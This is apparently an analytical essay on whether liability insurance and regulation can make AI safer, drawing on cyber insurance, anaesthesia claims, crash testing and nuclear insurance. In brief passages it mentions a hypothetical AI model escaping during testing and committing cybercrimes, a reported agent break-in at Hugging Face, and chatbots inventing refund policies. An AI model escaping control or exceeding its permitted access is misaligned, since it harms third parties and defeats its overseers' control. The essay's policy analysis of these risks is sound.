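Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, conclude that cyber insurers have helped companies pay for incidents and avoid liability but have done little to strengthen the companies' security. They blame the same problems that make cyber risk hard to price: companies kept many attacks secret, attackers changed their methods, and questionnaires revealed little about how well a company had set up its safeguards. Insurers also could not be sure they were requiring the right safeguards.

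Schwarcz and Wolff also argue, somewhat too strongly, that most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company learns that its security doesn't affect the price. Most of the cyber rate schedules that started from a base rate adjusted it for security, and many insurers now refuse applicants who lack basic controls. But the savings in those schedules were too small to pay for much security work, and minimum requirements give a company no reason to exceed them.

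A more troubling objection is that insurers sometimes make it harder to learn from an attack. After a breach, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because people suing the company could use the record as evidence. Trout, who is much more hopeful about insurance, confirms that lawyers have prevented investigators from sharing their findings even with the policyholder.

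A liability insurer can save money by leaving a breach report unwritten. Suppose the report would help a company fix its weaknesses and cut the chance of another $200,000 attack from 10% to 5%, saving $10,000 on average. It would also raise the chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit by three percentage points, which costs $30,000 on average. Without the report, the insurer saves $20,000. But the $30,000 would have gone to the victims of the breach, so avoiding it does not reduce harm, and the company remains easier to attack. Legal costs can be large enough to encourage such decisions. In a 2015 study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, slightly more than the $990,000 it spent detecting and investigating the breach.

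Talesh (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, drawing on interviews, observation and industry documents. Cyber insurers offer customers services for preventing and responding to attacks, often in partnership with security companies. Talesh considers these services largely symbolic, because they make the insurer and the customer look responsible without improving the customer's security much. Regulators and rating agencies then defer to insurers' practices without evidence that they work. This kind of research can show how the services operate and why customers buy them, but not how many breaches the same companies would have had without insurance.

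### Paying ransoms

Insurance may also encourage people other than the policyholder to cause losses. A criminal who expects an insurer to pay has more reason to attack. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) explains why insurers' usual methods are poorly suited to this problem. A deductible makes the policyholder more careful, but the criminal doesn't pay it. Required precautions may stop some attacks, but they don't make a successful attack less profitable.

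An insurer may have good reason to pay a ransom even if such payments leave insurers as a group worse off. Suppose criminals demand $400,000 from a company that would otherwise lose $1 million of insured income. By paying, the insurer saves $600,000. If the payment encourages further attacks that cost insurers $2 million in total, an insurer with 5% of the market bears only $100,000 of that. Its net gain is $500,000, while the industry loses $1.4 million.

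*The Dark Side of Insurance* goes further and suggests that insurers profit from hacking, because more attacks increase demand for cover. Events since 2019 only partly fit this. The ransomware surge first hurt insurers, who had not priced for it, but later let them collect far more in premiums. Insurers would gain most from a high and predictable level of crime. But that doesn't show they have tried to keep crime high, and an insurer still makes more money when its own customers suffer fewer attacks. None of this work establishes how many extra attacks insured ransoms have caused.

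### Crude premiums and better laws

Trout replies to the sceptics that even premiums based only on size and industry discourage companies from expanding recklessly, and that such premiums turn a possible future lawsuit into a cost managers pay this year.

The effect is probably weak in cyber insurance, where the base rate can rise far more slowly than a company's assets. A premium also has to discourage activity more than liability alone would. It may add nothing for a rich, well-informed company that already allows for lawsuits in its plans, but it could make a large difference for the start-up with $20,000, which would otherwise ignore most of the damage it might do.

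Trout's other reply is that the law can change what insurers find profitable. In the early 2000s, US states began to require companies that lost personal data to tell the people affected. Once a company has to disclose a breach, a lawyer can do less to hide it, so the insurer's money is better spent on preventing the next one. Trout also points to workers' compensation. In the 1910s, states made employers liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved over that period, so insurers do not account for the whole fall.

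Schwarcz and Wolff agree about disclosure. They point out that the federal government waited until 2022, a decade after the Homeland Security meeting, to pass a law requiring reports of cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Insurers would have had better data if it had acted sooner. The two sides disagree mainly about how much insurers could achieve once such laws exist.

### Claims that made anaesthesia safer

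Anaesthesia is a clearer example of insurance helping to reduce harm. According to Medical Economics, nearly 8% of closed malpractice claims in the United States in 1970 were against anaesthetists, who more recently made up about 4% of doctors. By the early 1980s, about two in every 10,000 patients given anaesthesia died, often because doctors could not reliably measure their breathing or oxygen.

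In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project. Society volunteers read insurers' files on closed malpractice cases, wrote a standard summary of each, and looked for common causes. Patients were often injured because they had received too little air or because the breathing tube had gone into the esophagus instead of the windpipe. A pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood through the skin, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, could warn the doctor in time.

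Some insurers offered discounts to anaesthetists who used both monitors and followed the society's standards, as Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, reported at the time. The discounts were between 15% and 25%, according to Trout and colleagues, who also give these figures for the results:

| Measure | 1970s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from anaesthesia | 1 in 10,000 patients | 1 in 100,000 patients |
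| Share of claims for death or permanent brain damage | 56% | 32% |

How far deaths fell is uncertain, because Medical Economics gives a rate for the early 1980s twice Trout and colleagues' figure for the 1970s. Anaesthetists' premiums also fell. Pierce's *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* compares them with those of the doctors who paid least, usually family doctors who did no surgery. Anaesthetists went from paying five times as much to 3.5 times at the insurer St. Paul, and from five times to three at Harvard's insurer. Premiums were falling for other doctors too, but changes that affected all doctors in the same proportion would not alter these ratios.

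Insurers supplied the claims files and some of the financial incentive. The society, however, funded the project, and its members did the work without pay, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF 2001). The project was also not the only cause of the improvement. OpenAnesthesia notes that doctors were already starting to use the new monitors and that the society recommended them for all anaesthetics in 1986. The project had barely begun by then, so it probably did more to confirm and spread the practice than to start it.

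Surgeons and obstetricians also had malpractice insurance, but their premiums did not fall as far, which suggests that insurance alone was not enough. Cyber insurers have also offered discounts of up to 25%, about what anaesthetists received. But anaesthetists knew which two devices to buy, and anyone could see whether the devices were in the operating room.

### Crash tests

US car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect occupants. Injury researchers first had to convince insurers that better car design would save more lives and money, according to Wiley (2014), in *Access to Health Care as an Incentive for Healthy Behavior*. Insurers then paid for research into safety standards and lobbied to make them law.

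Trout and colleagues report that people in a rollover crash are 27% less likely to be seriously injured or killed in a car from model years 2010 to 2016 than in one from 1995 to 1999, an improvement of about 2% a year. They attribute much of this improvement to changes manufacturers made to earn better ratings. That is plausible, because the institute tested roof strength, which matters when a car lands upside down.

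Trout and colleagues also say that insurers contributed to the 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, but the insurers' share of that much larger improvement is unknown. Governments also built safer roads and passed laws on seat belts and drink-driving, and in 1966 Congress created a federal agency that could force carmakers to adopt safety technology. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* describes how the agency had largely given up writing new rules by the mid-1980s and was recalling defective cars instead, until Congress began to push it back towards rule-making in 1991. The rollover improvements therefore came when regulators were becoming more active again. Ratings and rules may also have strengthened each other, because once manufacturers had shown that a safer design was affordable, regulators could require it.

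The institute's ratings put pressure on manufacturers, even though insurers mostly covered drivers, because buyers could compare cars. The ratings did not depend on insurers charging each driver the right price. Deployers' insurers could similarly pay for published tests of AI vendors' agents. The travel company could then choose a safer agent even if its own insurer offered no discount for it.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

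Anaesthesia and road safety had several advantages in common. AI agents have some of them, depending on the kind of loss.

| Condition | Anaesthesia | Car crashes | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm and can find its cause | Usually | Usually | Often for mistaken refunds, seldom for bad advice |
| A joint organisation studies the evidence | Closed Claims Project | IIHS | Mostly proposals |
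| Outsiders can check the safeguard | Yes | Yes | Yes for payment limits, only partly for a model's behaviour |
| The lesson stays useful | For decades | For years | Unclear |
| Most losses are accidents | Yes | Yes | True of errors, but not of attacks |

Competition is the main obstacle to a joint organisation. Trout and colleagues describe shared claims data and safety research as public goods, which benefit every insurer whether or not it pays for them. US antitrust exemptions allow insurers to pool data on losses, but insurers do not always use them.

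The speed of AI development could help or hinder insurers' efforts to make policyholders safer. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing a product, using it and learning from it takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars. A good safeguard could therefore spread much faster than airbags did. But a two-year study of whether it works would span three generations of agents, and its findings might no longer apply to the fourth.

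Many insurers are now withdrawing from AI instead of trying to make it safer. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal", because insurers exclude AI losses without saying what a company could do to be covered. Riedenstein expects withdrawal itself to improve safety, since companies that bear their own losses will want stricter standards. This could happen at companies with enough money to pay for their mistakes, but a company like the start-up has so little to lose that it would not have enough reason to buy the filter without an insurer requiring it.

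A payment limit that the agent cannot override may be the closest equivalent to the pulse oximeter for AI agents that handle money. It costs little, an auditor can check it in minutes, and it still works after the vendor replaces the model. Insurers could require such limits without waiting for years of claims. They have no equally simple safeguard to require against an agent giving a customer wrong visa advice.

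## How insurance and regulation act on AI developers and deployers

A payment limit on an agent is cheap, but many other safeguards are expensive. The small bank in the earlier example pays $32,000 a year to insure its customer-service agent. Suppose a better safeguard would cost the bank $50,000 a year, for a second AI model that checks every answer and an employee who reviews the answers it flags. A 25% discount on the premium would save the bank $8,000, about a sixth of that cost. Even if the safeguard prevented every claim and the insurer gave up the whole premium, the $32,000 saved would not cover the safeguard.

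The insurer could instead refuse to cover the agent without the safeguard. If the agent saves the bank $200,000 a year in staff costs, and the bank won't run it uninsured, the bank will pay the $50,000. But the safeguard would prevent at most $20,800 a year of insured losses, so the money is wasted unless it also prevents harm outside the policy, such as losses to customers who never complain. The bank might also find a less demanding insurer.

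Insurers have a better chance of influencing the vendor, which can build a safeguard once for all its customers. Suppose 100 similar banks use the same agent, and the vendor can protect all of them for $300,000 a year. The banks' insurance discounts for the safeguard would total $800,000 a year, or $8,000 each. The vendor could charge each bank $4,000 more and earn an extra $100,000 after costs, while each bank would be $4,000 better off.

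A vendor without insurance may also lose sales. Suppose a customer offers a contract that would bring in $80,000 a year in profit but requires insurance, and the insurer requires a $50,000 safeguard. The vendor still gains $30,000 by agreeing. General liability and cyber policies are already practically a requirement for selling AI to large companies, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout thinks large companies want vendors to be insured because they struggle to judge young vendors themselves, and that this demand explains the recent growth in AI insurance start-ups.

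There is little evidence yet that AI insurance or certification has made a product safer. Companies such as Cursor have obtained AIUC-1 certificates, and the process includes fixing faults and retesting. But neither insurers nor certifiers appear to have published how often agents failed before and after those fixes, or what the vendors changed. Even that information would not show whether the vendors would have fixed the same faults anyway to please their customers.

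That last possibility matters in Trout's framework, which separates accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm other people. A vendor whose agent keeps misquoting refund deadlines loses customers, so it has reason to improve the agent even without an insurer. A company has much less reason to prevent a rare accident that would mostly hurt strangers. Trout's example, published in 2025, is an AI model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a similar accident. He expects insurers to do the most good with such accidents, which mainly involve model developers.

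### When a developer cannot pay for the harm

Like the start-up with only $20,000 in the bank, a model developer can be judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer has $10 billion, one of its models could cause a $100 billion disaster, and extra testing would reduce the chance of that disaster by half a percentage point.

benefit to society = 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million

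benefit to the developer = 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million

If the testing costs $200 million, it is well worth doing, but the developer would lose $150 million by doing it.

Now suppose the developer has to buy $20 billion of liability insurance, roughly the most that Trout thinks any company can get from commercial insurers. The insurer pays for the first $20 billion of harm, and the developer pays for anything above that with its own money. The table shows how much the same half-point reduction is worth to the developer, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit.

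| Size of the accident | Benefit to society | Developer's gain without insurance | With insurance at a fixed premium | With a premium that follows the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $0 | $75 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $50 million | $50 million | $150 million |

For the $100 billion disaster, well-priced insurance triples the developer's gain, but the gain is still less than the cost of the testing. For the smaller accident, insurance gives the developer exactly the right incentive if the insurer can see the improvement, but removes the incentive the developer had before if it cannot. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would prefer insurance that pays only after the company has spent all its own money. The developer would then still gain $50 million from preventing the smaller accident, even at a fixed premium.

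Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, shows how little money a company may have left to pay claims. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion, but it announced bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In December a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, but the reports do not establish that these caused the bankruptcy. If a company in its position owed victims $100 million, the sale would cover less than a third of that, even if no other creditors were paid first.

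The largest developers are much richer. In 2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money, unless the accident frightened their investors. Trout writes that this conclusion surprised him, as he had previously treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem. A $1 trillion disaster, however, would make all of these companies judgment-proof.

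### How much insurance developers have

OpenAI may have less insurance than the widely reported $300 million. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that one of the Financial Times' sources said the true figure was significantly lower, and that all of them thought the cover was far too small for the multibillion-dollar claims the company could face. Even if the cover were $300 million, reducing the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point would save OpenAI's insurers only $1.5 million on average, so they have little reason to pay for a team of experts to examine its models.

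Anthropic has warned investors about the same shortage in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which says that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others without limit. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that there may be no single insurer able to cover such an incident. Insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much the company itself is paying.

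Developers can also set aside their own money. OpenAI has discussed forming a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive helps ensure that money is available to pay claims. But it adds no outsider who would lose money in an accident, so it gives the developer no new reason to be careful.

### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

Trout thinks other problems distort developers' decisions more than judgment-proofness does. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and their leaders talk about the race as if it will decide humanity's future. A company that spends six months studying a rare danger may fall behind one that doesn't. The companies most willing to race ahead are also likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. And a disaster at one developer could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the accident at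 Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but each developer would rather let the others pay to prevent it.

Safety research has the same problem as the fire-resistant roof, because competitors also benefit from it. If a project costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $40 million, none would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five could fund it at a profit.

As an informal test of whether money is the main problem, Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks they would not. But the same intuition counts against using insurance premiums to change their behavior. Insurers told Trout that they would charge about 6% to 10% of the policy limit to cover AI catastrophes. At 8%, a $2 billion policy would cost $160 million a year, and a 25% discount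 would save $40 million. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024. If its leaders would ignore a $20 billion reserve, they would probably ignore the discount too.

Trout's proposal therefore depends on who the insurer is and what it can demand. He compares two ways of making insurance compulsory.

| | The mandate he rejects | The mandate he recommends |
|---|---|---|
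| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, most of them small | Named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | At least $2 billion |
| Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Yes | No |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including a company's own captive | Insurers with a high financial rating, but no pure captives |

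Under the first mandate, insurers would compete for customers and learn from claims what to charge. Under the second, one claim might cost $2 billion, so insurers would have to study the danger in advance. Trout would ban pure captives, which insure only their parent company, because they lack the independence to restrain the parent and have no reason to do research for the whole industry.

No insurer is likely to sell the second kind of policy at present. Trout expects insurers to offer at most around $500 million of cover, well below $2 billion. He wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, inspect their safeguards, and pay for research they all need. If developers refused to form one, the government could make insurers provide the cover together through a joint underwriting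 association, probably at higher prices.

Insurance would have to influence developers mainly through its conditions of cover. In the $100 billion example, a $2 billion policy adds only $10 million to the developer's $50 million gain from the extra testing. But if developers needed the mutual's approval to operate legally, the mutual could require the testing.

A mutual for AI would be very small. Five developers paying $160 million each would contribute $800 million a year, so one $2 billion claim would use up two and a half years of premiums. The developers are also fierce competitors and might not want each other's engineers to see unreleased models. Trout notes that a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a rival, even with insurers' antitrust exemptions.

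### How nuclear insurance works

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as its model. In the industry's early years, US utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers would not sell. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The paper describes liability on the nuclear model as strict, exclusive and limited. Strict means that victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Exclusive means that only the operator is liable, so victims don't have to sue each supplier and insurers don't cover the same accident repeatedly. Limited means that the law caps total liability.

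The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* sets out who pays for a nuclear accident. The operator's own policy covers the first $500 million. Above that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the cost, up to about $158 million per reactor. If that isn't enough, a court can add another 5%.

$0.5 billion + (95 × $158 million) + (95 × $7.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

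For example, if an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the operator's policy would pay $500 million, and the owners would pay about $47 million for each reactor. Every owner therefore has a reason to worry about safety at the others' plants. If the accident caused $100 billion of damage, the scheme would leave about $84 billion unpaid, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more relief.

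Nuclear liability insurance got its main test at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available and advanced living expenses to families who left the area. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. After the accident, the regulator worried that an operator might be unable to afford to clean up its site, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleanup.

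Two insurers cover nuclear power plants. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, is the only seller of the liability policies, and its premiums depend partly on engineers' safety ratings of the plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites evidence that these ratings correlate with the regulator's reports. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the utilities, covers damage to the plants. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

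Insurers also seem to have estimated the danger of reactor accidents better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A 1975 government report had estimated one in every 20,000. With today's 95 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an accident about every four years, and the government's about every 210 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate closer to the truth. But insurers charge extra for risks they are unsure about, so part of their apparent accuracy may have been caution. The 1981 study also came after Three Mile Island, which may have affected the premiums it used.

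Trout reports that critical safety incidents at US nuclear plants have since fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". Insurers, the industry's own institute and a government regulator with the power to close plants were all active over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to insurers. The experience supports adding insurance to strict regulation but provides little evidence of what insurance could do without such regulation.

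AI developers would also be harder to insure than reactors. The average site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million policy, or 0.22% of the limit. Insurers quoted Trout rates for AI that are 27 to 45 times as high. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civil nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". With nuclear power, by contrast, an engineer can recognise a melted reactor core and can inspect the same reactor for 40 years.

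### Why insurers need liability law

As with the unwritten breach report, a liability insurer can gain more from reducing what victims recover than from reducing harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million safeguard would halve that chance. Under the law of negligence, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If they would succeed three times in ten:

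harm prevented = 0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million

insurer's saving = 30% × $5 million = $1.5 million

The insurer would not pay $2 million for a safeguard that saved it $1.5 million. But if $1 million of legal work reduced the victims' chance of success from 30% to 10%, the insurer would save $2 million, so it would hire the lawyers. Under strict liability, reasonable care would not be at issue, so the safeguard would save the insurer the full $5 million, provided that victims could show that the model caused the harm.

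Strict liability matters more if one insurer covers the whole industry. In negligence cases, courts tend to judge a company by what its competitors do. Trout points out that, under negligence rules, a monopoly insurer might avoid research that raises the industry's standards, because better practice at one developer could make the others look careless.

A company may not be legally liable for every accident its product causes. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that US law would hold a carmaker strictly liable if a programming bug made a self-driving car malfunction. If the car worked as designed and still crashed, he argued, the carmaker would not be liable as long as the design was reasonably safe and buyers knew about the remaining risk. The carmaker could warn buyers by disclosing the cost of insuring the car. This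 distinction is harder to apply to a language model, because a chatbot that invents a refund policy may have no identifiable bug.

Weil (2024) argues in *The limits of liability* that liability should be the centrepiece of AI regulation, but lists several kinds of harm it cannot deal with. Nobody is likely to win damages because AI-written misinformation affected an election, or because one developer's published research led its rivals to hurry. Governments can often avoid being sued. A developer could move to a country with weaker laws, and victims might then struggle to collect. Liability insurance has the same gaps, since the insurer has no reason to prevent harm that its customers will never pay for.

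For disasters too large for any company to pay for, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. Suppose an accident caused $50 million of harm but had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion. A court could order the developer to pay the $50 million plus 1% of $100 billion, or $1.05 billion. A developer with $10 billion could afford that, so it would have a reason to prevent the larger disaster. The method fails if the disaster comes without a near miss. Some states, including California, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so the threat there would affect developers directly rather than through their insurers.

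### Disclosure in California and fines in Europe

California has moved from liability toward disclosure. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made it clearer that developers were liable for certain catastrophes. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report their models' risks and their safeguards. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, it caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. They support the change because they doubt that insurers would turn greater liability into better safeguards. Trout welcomes the disclosure but also wants clear liability.

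Disclosure lets an insurer compare the safeguards a developer has described to the state with those on the developer's insurance application, and count serious incidents that the developer might otherwise have kept quiet. The law will help insurers of deployers much less, because it does not cover ordinary mistakes such as the travel company's refunds.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a developer with $20 billion of revenue, the maximum is $600 million. Suppose the law required the $200 million of testing in the earlier example, and a developer that skipped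 it had an even chance of receiving the maximum fine. The expected fine would be $300 million, so the developer would do the testing. With California's $1 million penalty, the expected fine would be $500,000.

A regulator can use these powers even if no one has been hurt and no victim has won in court, so it can act on the harms that Weil lists. But the powers apply only to what the law covers. Some lawyers argue that the EU act's research exemption protects internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

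### Insurers compared with regulators

A regulator can demand information from every developer, whereas an insurer can ask only those that want its cover. Both may struggle to understand the information they get, because most of the experts work for the developers. Trout hopes that a mutual insurer could borrow these experts. A regulator could do the same, though the experts might be lenient with their employer.

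Insurers can change their conditions at each policy renewal, which is often faster than governments can act. Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in October 2025 that the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents had still not taken effect. But insurers don't always act quickly. Cyber insurers sold policies for more than 20 years before ransomware losses made them check whether customers had multi-factor authentication.

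An insurer's main sanction is to refuse cover. This can stop a vendor whose customers insist on insurance, but a rich developer can carry on uninsured. If the law made insurance compulsory, refusing cover would be like withdrawing a licence. A single private insurer would then hold a power that normally belongs to the state, and a developer it turned down would need a way to appeal.

Insurers and regulators can both become too close to the companies they oversee. Cyber insurers keep their assessments light because customers can switch to another insurer. An AI mutual's customers would have no other insurer to switch to, but they would own the mutual. They might also use it to lobby for weaker liability laws. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of US liability reforms in the 1970s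 and 1980s found little sign that insurers had influenced them. This answer is only partly reassuring, because those insurers served millions of customers with different interests, while an AI mutual would serve a handful of very rich companies that all wanted the same thing.

### Could insurance displace regulation?

Legislators might treat compulsory insurance as a reason not to regulate AI themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff think something similar happened in cybersecurity, where officials long delayed requiring incident reports because they assumed the private sector, led by insurers, would collect the data.

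Trout calls the concern "very warranted" but thinks private and public rules can also support each other. Companies cooperate more readily with a private inspector when they expect the government to intervene if they don't. Insurers can try out a safeguard before the government makes it compulsory, as they did with airbags. In his 2024 paper, he says compulsory insurance is not a substitute for regulation.

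Supporters of AI insurance have different aims for it. CSIS proposes government help for the market so that insurance will speed up AI adoption, while Trout hopes that it will "help put brakes on" the race between developers. A government that wanted only faster adoption could subsidise cover and ask for little in return. Some developers are asking for more than insurance. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*.

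The order in which a government introduces insurance requirements and safety rules may also matter. Nuclear operators needed a government licence as well as insurance, so Congress could rely on insurers for compensation without relying on them alone for safety. The United States has no such licence for AI models. If it made insurance compulsory first, it could require the insurer to send its inspection reports to a public agency, which could use them to help write safety rules.
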